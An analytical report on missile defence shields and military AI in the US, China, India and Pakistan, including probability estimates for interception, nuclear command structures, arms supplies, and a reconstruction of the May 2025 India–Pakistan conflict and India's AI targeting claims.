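CBO expects that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system it analyzed. But Chinese planners also have to worry about a US first strike, after which the shield would face only China's surviving missiles.

Suppose ten single-warhead missiles survive and the shield has an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. On average, two get through. The chance that none gets through is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

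| Missiles launched | Chance of stopping each one | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 20 | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |

America's existing ground-based interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. At that rate, firing two at each missile would give roughly the 0.8 figure, but interceptions would be harder in a real attack.

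A shield also makes a first strike more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the shield then stops 80% of the missiles that are launched. Each launcher then has only a 2% chance of landing a warhead. The chance that no warhead lands is about 13%, compared with 0.003% without the shield. No sane president would gamble on 13%, but a Chinese planner has to consider what better launcher-finding software and a better shield might achieve together in 2035, and cannot inspect either of them.

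China can improve these odds by putting several warheads on each missile. If the ten surviving missiles carried three each and released them before any interceptor arrived, the shield would face 30 warheads. About six would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would fall to 0.1%.

Failures may come in groups, as they may in attacks on launchers. If discrimination software mistakes one Chinese decoy for a warhead, it will probably mistake all the others too.

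### Decoys and cheap missiles

The traditional argument against missile defence is that the attacker can add targets more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. CBO's design includes 180 large ground-based interceptors for hitting warheads in space. If each attacking missile released one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and the defender fired two interceptors at every object, nine missiles would use up all 180. If AI could rule out eight of every nine decoys, the same interceptors would be enough for 45 missiles. The software would have to be very reliable, though, because any warhead it misclassified as a decoy would pass through that layer unopposed.

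Orbiting interceptors partly avoid this problem by attacking before the missile releases its decoys, but they are expensive. CBO's figures imply 780 satellites for each missile the system can engage at once. At $22 million per satellite, preparing for one more missile from the same region would cost about $17 billion if the numbers scale evenly, and China could build many missiles for that amount. The Pentagon would also have to replace the satellites every five years.

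Guetlein accepts part of this criticism. He told the Senate that using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons was "economically untenable" in the long term, and he is counting on new technology to reverse that imbalance. The criticism also applies less to his first-stage aims, since North Korea has few missiles and a surprise attack on American leaders might involve only a handful. Defending against such an attack could even be stabilising, because a president who expected to survive would have less reason to launch on warning.

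China cannot tell whether a US shield is meant to stop a handful of missiles or the missiles China would have left after a US first strike. The Congressional Budget Office expects that Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with their existing missiles, but might still add more to be sure.

### Objections from Beijing and Moscow

In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and complained that it ignored the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. After Trump presented the plan at the White House on 20 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said it would raise the risk of turning space into a battlefield. Putin's spokesman was milder at that point, calling missile defence a sovereign matter for the United States.

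Russia has also built weapons to get past American defences. When Putin presented the Avangard glider and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile in 2018, he said they were a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Guetlein listed both weapons in his testimony among the threats that make Golden Dome necessary. Each government's stated reason is true but leaves out how its own actions contributed to the other's.

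China's shield is less clearly a reaction to Golden Dome. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that engineers at a radar institute in Nanjing had developed a prototype platform that could merge data from many sensors and track up to 1,000 missiles at once. The platform processes warning data and has no interceptors, though some headlines called it China's own golden dome. Work on it probably began before Trump's order, which came only eight months before the report. China has been testing interceptors against missiles in space since 2010.

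The American project also has a long history. The Air Force started a programme for orbital interceptors in 1961, and FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the current plan as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a design that grew out of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Some American officials would therefore want a space shield whoever the enemy was. China's build-up helps explain why the order named stronger rivals than North Korea, and cheaper rockets helped make the idea look affordable again.

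### India's Sudarshan Chakra

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra in his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2025. The name refers to the spinning disc that the Hindu god Krishna uses as a weapon. Modi recalled Pakistan's missile and drone attacks that May and promised that by 2035 a shield would cover important sites across India, including hospitals, railways and places of worship. He said the system would also strike back at the attacker, so the plan includes offensive weapons.

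Much of the shield consists of equipment India already owned or was developing. *S-400, कुशा और आकाश*, a report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran, lists Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, the Indian-made Akash, a long-range Indian missile called Kusha and the country's ballistic missile defence programme. The plan to connect them in one network is new.

India has tested some parts of the shield. On 23 August 2025, eight days after the speech, its Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) tested a short-range system combining two kinds of missile and a laser. Kusha made its first flight in July 2026. The Week's *India's Kusha missile system, capable of destroying fighter jets, missiles* (2026) lists three versions, with ranges of 150, 250 and 400 km, and gives 2028 to 2030 as the expected deployment period. One successful flight is an early step, and claims that Kusha will stop hypersonic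 weapons remain unproven.

The role of AI in Sudarshan Chakra is mostly still planned. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, said in August 2025 that the shield would have to combine sensors on land, at sea and in space, and that this would require AI and large-scale data analysis. His description of the task is reasonable, but it does not identify any software in service.

Cheap drones seem to worry Indian designers as much as nuclear missiles do. In The Week's *Why using an S-400 against a cheap drone doesn't add up* (2026), a DRDO director general argues that a defender who fires expensive missiles at inexpensive drones cannot do so for long. He wants a layered system, presumably so that cheaper weapons can deal with the drones. AI would then have to quickly choose a weapon for each target, much as in Golden Dome but with far more small targets and shorter distances.

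### One week in August

Pakistan announced its Army Rocket Force, a command for conventional missiles, in the same week as Modi's speech. The dates do not support a sequence in which Washington builds a shield, India copies it and Pakistan creates a rocket force to break through India's version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | India first tests an interceptor against a ballistic missile |
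| October 2018 | India orders the S-400 from Russia |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump orders the shield later named Golden Dome |
| May 2025 | India and Pakistan fight for four days |
| 14 August 2025 | Pakistan announces the Army Rocket Force |
| 15 August 2025 | Modi announces Sudarshan Chakra |

Pakistan's announcement came a day before India's, so it cannot have been a response to Modi's speech. Pakistani intelligence might have learned of India's plan in advance, but there is no public evidence that it did. India could have added a paragraph to the speech overnight in response to Pakistan, but it could not have designed a national defence network in a day, and the main components were years old. The simplest explanation is that both governments spent the summer drawing lessons from the same four days of fighting and announced the results on their independence days, 14 and 15 August.

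The dates rule out only a reaction between the two announcements. Pakistan may still enlarge its rocket force because of India's shield, and it has responded to Indian missile defence before. In January 2017 it tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, and said the aim was to keep its missiles effective as missile defences spread in the region. The test came ten years after India's first interception, which is enough time to develop a missile, and carrying several warheads fits the stated aim. But Pakistan was reacting to an Indian programme almost two decades older than Golden Dome.

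### Whose shield India copied

India may have partly imitated the American project. Golden Dome was in the news for months before Modi announced Sudarshan Chakra, and he presented scattered air-defence programmes as one national shield, much as Trump had. But Israel's Iron Dome was another possible model. It was famous long before 2025, and Trump's own order was titled "The Iron Dome for America". The shared completion date of 2035 is weak evidence of imitation, because in August 2025 Trump was still promising to finish within three years, and the Pentagon's 2035 date became public later.

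China is a more convincing secondary cause. In July 2024 DRDO tested an interceptor system that it said could defend against missiles with a range of 5,000 km. Pakistan's longest-range missile flies about 2,750 km, so that part of the shield makes most sense against China. India's border dispute with China is reason enough to want such a defence, even without any American influence, but a larger Chinese arsenal, built mainly with the United States in mind, makes the need more pressing.

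The conflict with Pakistan best explains why India announced the shield when it did, and why the plan includes defending against drones and protecting ordinary public buildings. India would probably have kept buying air defences after May 2025 even if Golden Dome had never existed. Golden Dome may have influenced how India presented the shield, and perhaps how ambitious the plan was.

Chinese exports may be a clearer way for the US–China rivalry to affect South Asia. China has reportedly offered Pakistan the HQ-19, an interceptor that China developed for its own defence and that is comparable to the American THAAD system. If Pakistan buys it, Indian planners will have to consider a Pakistani missile shield as well as their own.

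## India and Pakistan: what each is building and against whom

AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in India or Pakistan, according to Khan (2026) in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, but both countries are adding it to their conventional forces. Pakistan justifies most of its military programmes by citing the threat from India. India could cite China or Pakistan as a threat, but its official statements on AI often name neither.

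### Nuclear command in India

India's clearest official account of its nuclear command is a press release from January 2003. Only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council under the national security adviser supplies information for the Political Council's decisions and carries them out, and the Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. Saalman notes that the government also approved alternative chains of command for a retaliatory strike, presumably in case an attack killed the leaders.

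In the same press release, India promises massive retaliation for a nuclear attack. India also keeps the option of answering a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, an exception to no first use that China does not make.

A government that intends to retaliate only after being hit has less need for AI that speeds up missile warning. It might want AI more for working out what had survived, who had attacked and which targets to strike. Those tasks fall to the Executive Council, but there is no public evidence that it uses AI for them.

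India has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but SIPRI sees signs that it may be starting to keep some warheads on their launchers in peacetime, according to Republic World's *India's Nuclear Arsenal Climbs to 190, Moving Past Pakistan* (2026). The signs are India's submarine patrols and its placing of land-based missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that keep a missile ready to fire. SIPRI estimates that India has put a small number of warheads on a missile submarine that goes on patrol, according to ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026). Storing warheads and missiles separately protects against a mistaken launch. An armed submarine at sea lacks that protection, so it depends more on codes, communications and its crew.

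### India's military AI

In 2019, after a task force had studied military AI, India created a Defence AI Council under the defence minister and a Defence AI Project Agency to spread AI through the armed forces. The defence ministry set aside one billion rupees (about $12 million) a year for AI projects. For comparison, India spent an estimated $2.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to figures from the campaign group ICAN reported in Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear weapons spending rose 18% in 2025, faster than India* (2026). The AI figure leaves out a lot of spending, because software built into a fighter or a satellite is paid for from other budgets.

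Satellites may matter most for nuclear stability. India plans to speed up the launch of 52 surveillance satellites that use AI, according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine run by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. If each satellite could photograph a Pakistani missile base twice a day, at evenly spaced times, India would get a new image about every 14 minutes, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h could go only about 9 km between images. The real gaps would be longer, because satellite passes bunch together, clouds block cameras and India would use some of the satellites to watch China or the ocean. Even so, India would have far more such satellites than it has now. Its cabinet approved the project in October 2024, before the conflict of May 2025, though the conflict could explain why India now wants to launch the satellites sooner.

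Akashteer, the Indian army's network for connecting air-defence radars and weapons, is harder to classify. South Asian Voices calls it fully AI-powered, but that description does not specify what the AI does. Computers merged radar tracks and assigned targets long before machine learning, so an automated network may contain little AI.

The newest project is an agreement that the Indian AI company Sarvam signed with the joint headquarters of the armed forces in October 2026. Sarvam will build applications for operations, training and decision support. The ministry's priorities include finding targets and combining data "across the sensor-to-shooter loop", with people overseeing operational decisions, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). That account comes largely from the company. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam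 to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists areas of cooperation that sound less tied to combat, including research, knowledge management and training. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it shows what the two sides intend but does not prove that any unit has the software.

The agreement will give all three services access to the same underlying models. This saves money and lets the navy learn from the army's projects. But if a model mistakes one kind of lorry for a missile launcher, army and air force analysts may both repeat the mistake, and their matching reports will look like independent confirmation.

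### Factories, ships and aircraft

Saalman found few official Indian statements about AI and nuclear weapons. A 2018 task force report listed nuclear warfare among the fields where AI might be used but gave no details. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI covered robots, logistics, cyber security and much else without using the word "nuclear". When Saalman interviewed Indian officials in 2018, they refused to discuss the subject. India may be keeping its work in this area secret or may be doing little.

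Saalman's strongest link between AI and India's nuclear force is in manufacturing. In February 2025 the director of a government missile laboratory reportedly said it was using AI to streamline production of the Agni, Prithvi and Akash missiles. Software can compare data on materials, aerodynamics and engines to predict how a missile will perform and find flaws before assembly. The claim is plausible, but it rests on a single defence-news website. Saalman also describes all three missiles as nuclear carriers, although Akash is an air-defence missile that most estimates of India's nuclear force leave out. In any case, using AI in manufacturing could make India's missiles more reliable without affecting the decision to fire one.

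The Indian navy is thought to be adding AI to the system that monitors engines, electrical power and damage on its next generation of warships, including nuclear-powered ones. On a missile submarine this would probably be stabilising, because a boat that breaks down less often can spend more time hidden at sea.

The evidence for AI on India's aircraft is weaker than it first appears. Saalman writes that India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, include a French AI processor that handles images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. India received these jets by 2022, but one of the articles she cites reported the AI upgrade to the Rafale's camera pod only in November 2024, so the delivery of the jets is not evidence that India has the upgrade, though it may have bought it since. For the older Mirage 2000, she infers that India's jets might have AI because France has added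 it to its own.

India's drone projects are better documented, and most have conventional roles. They include the Ghatak, a stealthy combat drone still in development, and Indrajaal, a system for protecting sites such as nuclear installations from enemy drones. An Indian company displayed three underwater drones in 2020. One could operate for eight hours, long enough to inspect a harbour but much too short to follow a missile submarine on patrol.

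### China or Pakistan?

Official Indian releases on military AI mostly concern guarding borders, fighting terrorism and stopping smugglers. India borders two nuclear-armed countries, China and Pakistan, but terrorism in Indian politics usually means Pakistan. The Sarvam announcement cites self-reliance as its reason and names no rival.

India is developing weapons with both Pakistan and China in mind. Modi cited Pakistan's 2025 attacks to justify the Sudarshan Chakra missile shield. India's planned Integrated Rocket Force, which would put conventional and nuclear-capable missiles under one command, is largely a response to China, according to Das (2023) in *The State of Nuclear Instability in South Asia*. Indian officials worry about both Chinese and Pakistani vessels in the Indian Ocean, so India could use its underwater drones against either country.

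South Asian Voices describes China as India's long-term concern in AI and Pakistan as India's current "key security challenge". SIPRI similarly believes that India's nuclear planning increasingly concentrates on missiles that can reach all of China while still paying attention to Pakistan, according to The News of Pakistan.

### Nuclear command in Pakistan

Pakistan's National Command Authority, a group of senior ministers and officers chaired by the prime minister, decides on nuclear use. Its staff, the Strategic Plans Division, handles planning, weapon development, budgets, storage and the movement of nuclear forces, and transmits any launch order. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes a former official of the division who considers it unlike any organisation in another nuclear state. Few outsiders would be in a position to object if the division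 wanted to use AI in both its planning and its communications, though it has not disclosed any such plan.

The army's formal power has grown since then. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made the army chief the chief of defence forces as well. It also created a commander for the strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the chief's recommendation.

A former head of Pakistan's missile development complex said in 2013 that Pakistan kept each weapon in three or four parts at different places and would assemble it only at the last moment. If this is still true, a false alarm could not lead to an immediate launch. But in a crisis Pakistan would have to drive the parts to the launchers, and Indian satellites and image-recognition software might detect the convoys. Pakistan would want to start early to avoid being attacked before it finished, and India might take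 this as preparation for an attack.

Under its policy of "full-spectrum deterrence", Pakistan aims to have nuclear weapons for every level of war with India, from battlefield use to strikes on distant cities, with ranges of up to 2,750 km. General Kidwai, now an adviser to the command authority, said in May 2024 that Pakistan does not have a no-first-use policy. A year earlier he had said that India's strategic weapons had "no place" to hide. Pakistan's missiles can reach all of India, but Pakistan would have to find a mobile Indian launcher before it could hit it.

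The Nasr missile has a range of only about 60 km. Pakistan built it to stop an attack it believed India was planning, known as Cold Start, in which eight or nine brigades would cross the border within days, before Pakistan could justify a nuclear response. Kidwai puts that force at 32,000 to 36,000 troops. A Nasr crew would have to operate near the front, where small Indian drones could find it. Its commanders might then have to choose between firing early and losing the weapon to an attack that India thought was conventional.

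Outsiders know less about Pakistan's nuclear forces than about those of most other nuclear states. The government has never published the size of its arsenal, and most details of its doctrine come from retired officials. Kristensen and colleagues rely heavily on satellite images because, they caution, Indian and Pakistani media both exaggerate. Even with the images, they often cannot tell whether a base has a nuclear role, a conventional one or both. Indian engineers would face the same problem, because they cannot train software to recognise nuclear units without reliable examples.

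### The air force's AI and the army's rockets

Pakistan's best-known military AI organisation is the air force's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, set up in 2020. According to South Asian Voices, it works on recognising threats, merging data from several sensors, and "cognitive" electronic warfare. A cognitive jammer is meant to identify an unfamiliar radar signal and find a response during the flight, whereas an ordinary jammer looks up the signal in a library and uses a prepared response.

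In February 2026 Pakistan's air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise that combined AI, cyber operations, piloted aircraft and armed drones. Such an exercise cannot show how well the software would work against Indian jamming and decoys. Khan writes that the Pakistani army is also investing in AI for surveillance and drones, mainly to offset India's growing technical lead.

The Army Rocket Force, announced in August 2025, has more hardware to show. Pakistan tested three Fatah missiles in autumn 2026. On 6 October it fired a longer-range version of the Fatah-4 cruise missile, as reported in Pakistan Observer's *Pakistan tests Upgraded Fatah-4 Missile with Enhanced Precision, Survivability* (2026). A week later it tested an extended-range Fatah-2, which the state broadcaster, Radio Pakistan, called hypersonic in *Pakistan Army test-fires Hypersonic Fatah-2 ER Ballistic Missile* (2026).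 On 18 November the army launched the supersonic Fatah-3. Radio Pakistan's announcement, *Pakistan Army launches Fatah-3 Supersonic Cruise Missile* (2026), praises the missile's navigation and propulsion but does not mention AI.

Pakistan presents the force as conventional. Akram (2026), in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, says Pakistan is developing it separately from its nuclear missiles to avoid unintended escalation. Akram is a former Pakistani ambassador and a partisan source, but keeping the two separate is a sound idea. Das criticises India's planned rocket force for combining them. If one force fires both kinds of missile, Pakistan or China could mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one.

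Separate commands help only if the enemy can tell the missiles apart. An Indian radar operator can see a missile's speed and path but can't tell from them whether it belongs to the Army Rocket Force.

### What other countries supply

China, the United States and other suppliers have visibly affected both countries' armed forces. The table lists some of the main deals and offers.

| Recipient | Equipment or agreement | Supplier and date | Public evidence of AI |
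|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | PRSS-1 imaging satellite | China, launched July 2018 | None identified |
| Pakistan | HQ-9 air-defence missiles | China, in service October 2021 | None identified |
| Pakistan | J-10C fighters | China, in service March 2022 | None identified |
| Pakistan | Eight Hangor submarines, half to be built in Pakistan | China, four launched from April 2024 to December 2025 | None identified |
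| Pakistan | 40 J-35 stealth fighters | China, purchase plan made public in June 2025 | None identified |
| Pakistan | HQ-19 interceptors and KJ-500 radar aircraft | China, offered in 2025 | None identified |
| India | 36 Rafale fighters | France, ordered in 2016 | Upgrade exists, but India may not have it |
| India | 26 Rafale Marine fighters | France, ordered in April 2025 | Described as AI-enabled, function unclear |
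| India | Agreements on secure communications and on map data | United States, September 2018 and October 2020 | None, though AI could use the data |
| India | 31 MQ-9B drones | United States, ordered in October 2024 | None identified |
| India | Heron and Harop drones | Israel, several purchases | Harop can home in on radar signals, which does not require machine learning |

Nothing in the table proves that China or the United States has given India or Pakistan AI for finding nuclear missiles, though modern fighters and radars may well contain some machine learning that their makers have not advertised. The clearest case of AI made for either country's military is software planned by Sarvam, an Indian company.

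The supplies could still affect how each side uses AI. A radar aircraft such as the KJ-500 can detect a target and send its position through a data link to a fighter, whose pilot can then attack with the fighter's own radar off. Software can merge the reports and suggest which aircraft should fire. If Pakistan buys the KJ-500 and connects it to Chinese-made fighters, it will have a much better network for AI to use, wherever the AI comes from.

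Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, has argued in parliament that Chinese and Pakistani forces are closely integrated. South Asian Voices looked at the Pakistan Air Force's AI centre and found mostly local development and training, some research exchanges with China, and no sign of shared operational systems or live data links. This evidence covers only one centre, and China and Pakistan could share data elsewhere.

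The submarines will eventually carry Babur-3, a nuclear-capable cruise missile, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of Pakistan*, a page on the website GlobalMilitary. If they do, China will have helped Pakistan build a second-strike force at sea without transferring any AI. Quiet submarines could also make Pakistan less afraid of Indian software that searches for launchers on land.

American supplies to India are easier to connect to the US–China rivalry. Das describes American policy as a bet on India as a military partner against China. A 2020 agreement between the United States and India gives India access to American map and satellite data, which can help guide missiles and drones. The two countries signed it four months after a deadly clash on India's border with China, although they had discussed it for years. In 2023 they began a programme of cooperation on advanced technologies, including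 AI.

The American scholar Ashley Tellis has proposed going much further by giving India designs for thermonuclear weapons and naval reactors so that it could compete better with China. Das opposes this because he expects Pakistan to try to match whatever India gains. Washington has not adopted the proposal.

But many suppliers have their own reasons for selling. India develops its BrahMos missile jointly with Russia and flies Israeli Heron drones. Pakistan flies the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 alongside the Chinese CH-4. Israel and Turkey would probably keep selling drones even if the United States and China stopped competing.

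### Six minutes

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Das puts the flight time at about six minutes, during which Pakistan had to judge whether the missile carried a warhead. Pakistan did not retaliate. Das thinks India's declared conventional role for the missile may have helped, but doubts Pakistan would be as calm in a war. Akram considers BrahMos a nuclear delivery system as well as a conventional one, and puts the reaction time between the two countries at three minutes.

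A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose one in South Asia takes six minutes. If radar needs one minute to detect it and officers need two minutes to identify it and another to reach a leader, the leader has two minutes to decide. AI that identified the missile a minute faster would give the leader three minutes instead of two, but there would still be almost no time to discover that the software was wrong. If the flight took three minutes, the missile would land before the leader heard about it.

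Neither country could count on launching its nuclear missiles in so short a time, especially if Pakistan still keeps its weapons unassembled. The pressure to disperse launchers and assemble weapons would therefore come while the crisis was still developing.

Short distances also make AI more useful for finding launchers, because the missile's flight accounts for less of the total delay. Suppose again that a launcher drives at 40 km/h, that the image is ten minutes old and that software saves 50 minutes of analysis. With a 30-minute missile flight, the software shrinks the area where the launcher could be to about a fifth. With a six-minute flight, it shrinks the area to about a seventeenth, from 6,100 km² to 360 km².

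India and Pakistan each have fewer nuclear weapons to hide than the United States, but an attacker would also have fewer to destroy. In peacetime, the survival of their weapons may depend more on the number of storage sites than on the number of warheads. If Pakistan kept 170 warheads at ten sites, an attacker would have only ten places to hit. Dispersing the weapons would create more targets and make the force harder to destroy, but it would also alarm India.

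Khan worries most that AI can cause this kind of fear even when it has no role in nuclear command. For instance, Pakistani leaders might come to believe that India could track their airbases, command centres and missile units.

South Asian Voices describes a more extreme danger, in which one false alarm triggers automated retaliation before politicians understand what has happened. This could happen in air defence, where an automatic system might shoot down an aircraft by mistake. Software could launch a retaliatory missile strike only if it had been given the authority to do so, and there is no public evidence that either government has given it. A more realistic worry is that a hurried officer will trust a wrong assessment.

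The two armies have a hotline between their directors of military operations. Khan proposes adding a dedicated line for drone incidents and requiring officers to get a second confirmation before an automated air-defence system attacks more targets during an unclear alert. South Asian Voices suggests connecting the existing hotline to both air forces and sharing records of radio signals within 12 hours of suspected jamming. The records would arrive much too late to stop a mistake that happens within six minutes, but they might help prevent another.

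### How much China explains

Das's cascade runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. His example of the last link is the sea-based Babur-3 missile, which Pakistan introduced in 2017, after India had commissioned a nuclear-powered missile submarine. India had launched that submarine in 2009, so Pakistan had years to prepare a response.

Akram argues that the warheads India has now deployed must be aimed at Pakistan rather than China, because China is so much stronger that India could not risk a confrontation with it. The conclusion does not follow, because a weaker country has more reason to want a nuclear deterrent, and Akram himself defends Pakistan's weapons as the answer to a stronger India.

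The hardware partly supports him, however. India's first submarine-launched missile, the K-15, has a range of about 700 km, enough to hit parts of Pakistan from the Arabian Sea but too little to reach China's major inland cities from the Indian Ocean. The newer K-4 flies about 3,500 km and could reach much of China from the Bay of Bengal. It is unclear which of the two carries the deployed warheads. Even if it is the K-4, Pakistan cannot assume that a missile built for use against China will never be aimed at Karachi.

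Kristensen and colleagues also put India at the centre of Pakistan's planning. They expect Pakistan's arsenal to reach perhaps 200 warheads by the late 2020s and then level off, unless India greatly expands its own arsenal or its conventional forces. This is compatible with Das's sequence, since India might expand because of China. But Pakistan could also build more warheads in response to Indian conventional weapons such as tanks, not just missiles.

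In December 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on the state organisation that develops Pakistan's missiles, and accused Pakistan of working on missiles that could eventually reach the United States. Pakistan's rivalry with India alone would be hard to accept as the reason for that range, and American officials suspect that Pakistan has another aim. Pakistan denies the accusation, and no such missile is known to be in service.

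### Four programmes, three tests

The timing of India's Integrated Rocket Force fits a response to China. China created its Rocket Force at the end of 2015, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in June 2020, and India's top general was publicly discussing a rocket force by 2021. Das reports that India modelled its force on China's. But the border dispute would have given India a reason to build such a force even if China and the United States had been on good terms. The US–China rivalry probably contributed only indirectly, by helping to shape the Chinese force that India copied.

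India's Defence AI Council could have been an imitation of American and Chinese initiatives, since it followed them closely. The Pentagon started Project Maven and China published its national AI plan in 2017, India's task force reported in 2018, and the council followed in 2019. The official reasons for the council are weaker evidence of imitation, because they concern borders, terrorism and, later, self-reliance. With its huge software industry, India would surely have found military uses for AI at some point, but the American and Chinese examples may have brought the decision forward by a few years.

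The Pakistani air force opened its AI centre about a year after India created its council, which was enough time to set up an office in response. Khan's account of Pakistan's motives also fits a response to India. Pakistan had shot down an Indian fighter in the air battle of February 2019 and would have wanted to keep its edge. But its air force was also buying modern radars and jammers, so it needed people who understood AI anyway. China may have helped with research and training, although there is little sign that the centre depends on Chinese help.

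The Army Rocket Force has the clearest local cause, the May 2025 conflict, in which India struck bases deep inside Pakistan. Pakistan announced the force three months later. *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals* (2026), from the Indian army think tank CLAWS, treats it as a response to the failure of deterrence. The paper quotes an official of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division who reportedly accepted that "if force is employed, deterrence by definition has failed". Pakistan had already tested the first two Fatah missile types by the end of 2023, so without the conflict the army would probably still have bought the missiles, but it might not have created a separate command for them so soon.

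## The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and asked for an international inquiry (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*). On 7 May the two countries began four days of fighting with missiles, drones and artillery. India says it used AI heavily. Pakistan has said much less about its own use, and most of what is known about both sides comes from their own officials.

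### From the first strikes to the ceasefire

Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, reconstructed the sequence of events in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). He published it 18 days after the ceasefire and expected it to need corrections.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab. It had not attacked so deep inside Punjab since the war of 1971, and it had never used cruise missiles against Pakistan. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Within hours Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. Both governments could have stopped there, but Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders decided that the shootdowns would not deter another Indian attack.

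That night India reported drone attacks on 15 places. Pakistan denied making any such attacks until the last night of the conflict. On the morning of 8 May India sent Israeli-made drones against Pakistani air-defence radars and said it had disabled one at Lahore. Indian officials considered this a reply in kind, but Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw an unprovoked attack on their second-largest city. The next night followed much the same pattern.

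On the night of 9–10 May, Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India for the first time. India struck at least 11 military sites that night, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad at about 2:30 a.m. Pakistan time. Meanwhile the armies were shelling each other in Kashmir, where more than 50 people died. Total deaths in both countries were probably under 200. The two armies' directors of military operations agreed a ceasefire by telephone at 3:30 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, and President Trump announced it about two hours later.

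The table compares the governments' claims with the evidence Clary found.

| Disputed point | Pakistan's claim | India's claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | Six | Some, number not given | Up to four |
| People killed in the first strikes | 40 civilians | Over 100 terrorists | Many terrorists unlikely, since Pakistan expected the attack |
| Pakistani drones, 7–9 May | No attack | Several hundred attacks | Videos of Indian air defences firing, and debris |
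| Damage to Indian bases on 10 May | Major damage, 15 airbases targeted | Limited damage at four sites | Little or none visible from space |
| Indian S-400 air-defence system | Part of one destroyed | Attack failed | No picture of a damaged system |

On 31 May, after Clary's study appeared, India's top general admitted for the first time that India had lost jets, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In June the head of the French air force said he had seen evidence of three Indian losses, including a French-made Rafale, Samaa TV reports. India says it shot down Pakistani aircraft but has not published proof. Its attacks on 10 May are better documented, because commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the airbases it named.

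### Nuclear signals

Both governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. The clearest nuclear signal came at 7:30 a.m. Pakistan time on 10 May, when the military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. Three hours later the defence minister said nobody had scheduled a meeting. In between, Pakistan's leaders had probably begun working with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on a ceasefire.

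On 8 May US Vice President Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but around noon the next day in Washington (9:30 p.m. in India) he phoned Prime Minister Modi after receiving what officials described to CNN as alarming intelligence. The call came hours before the heaviest strikes and the announcement about the command authority, so neither can have prompted it. Clary suggests that American agencies had seen preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but no public evidence shows which.

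Almost no evidence supports the rumour that India bombed an alleged nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near the airbase at Sargodha. The Indian Air Force denied it, and one video offered as proof dates from 2015.

### India's 94 per cent

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the conflict, described the army's use of AI to reporters in October 2025. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that the army combined 23 applications to follow the battle and assess strikes afterwards. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the most important application for targeting drew on 26 years of records of Pakistani radio emissions, including where each piece of equipment had been and which unit used it.

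Such records are useful because transmitters have recognisable frequencies and patterns of use. If a radio that one artillery regiment has used for years begins transmitting from a new valley, the regiment's guns are probably there too. Software can make many such inferences and compare them with live data from drones, radars and satellites. Sahni said the combination located equipment such as guns and missile units with 94% accuracy.

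The figure could mean that the software found 94 of every 100 guns present, or that 94 of every 100 positions it reported were real. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The figure also depends on how far off a position could be and still count as correct, since artillery can use a position that is wrong by 50 metres but not one that is wrong by 5 km. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) takes the figure to mean that one strike in 17 might be wrong, but Sahni was describing how well the army located equipment, not how often it hit the right target.

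The army could support the claim by releasing a sample of predicted positions, with times, for outsiders to compare with satellite images from the same hours. The images India published after the strikes cannot be used to test the claim because they show airbases, whose fixed locations are on public maps.

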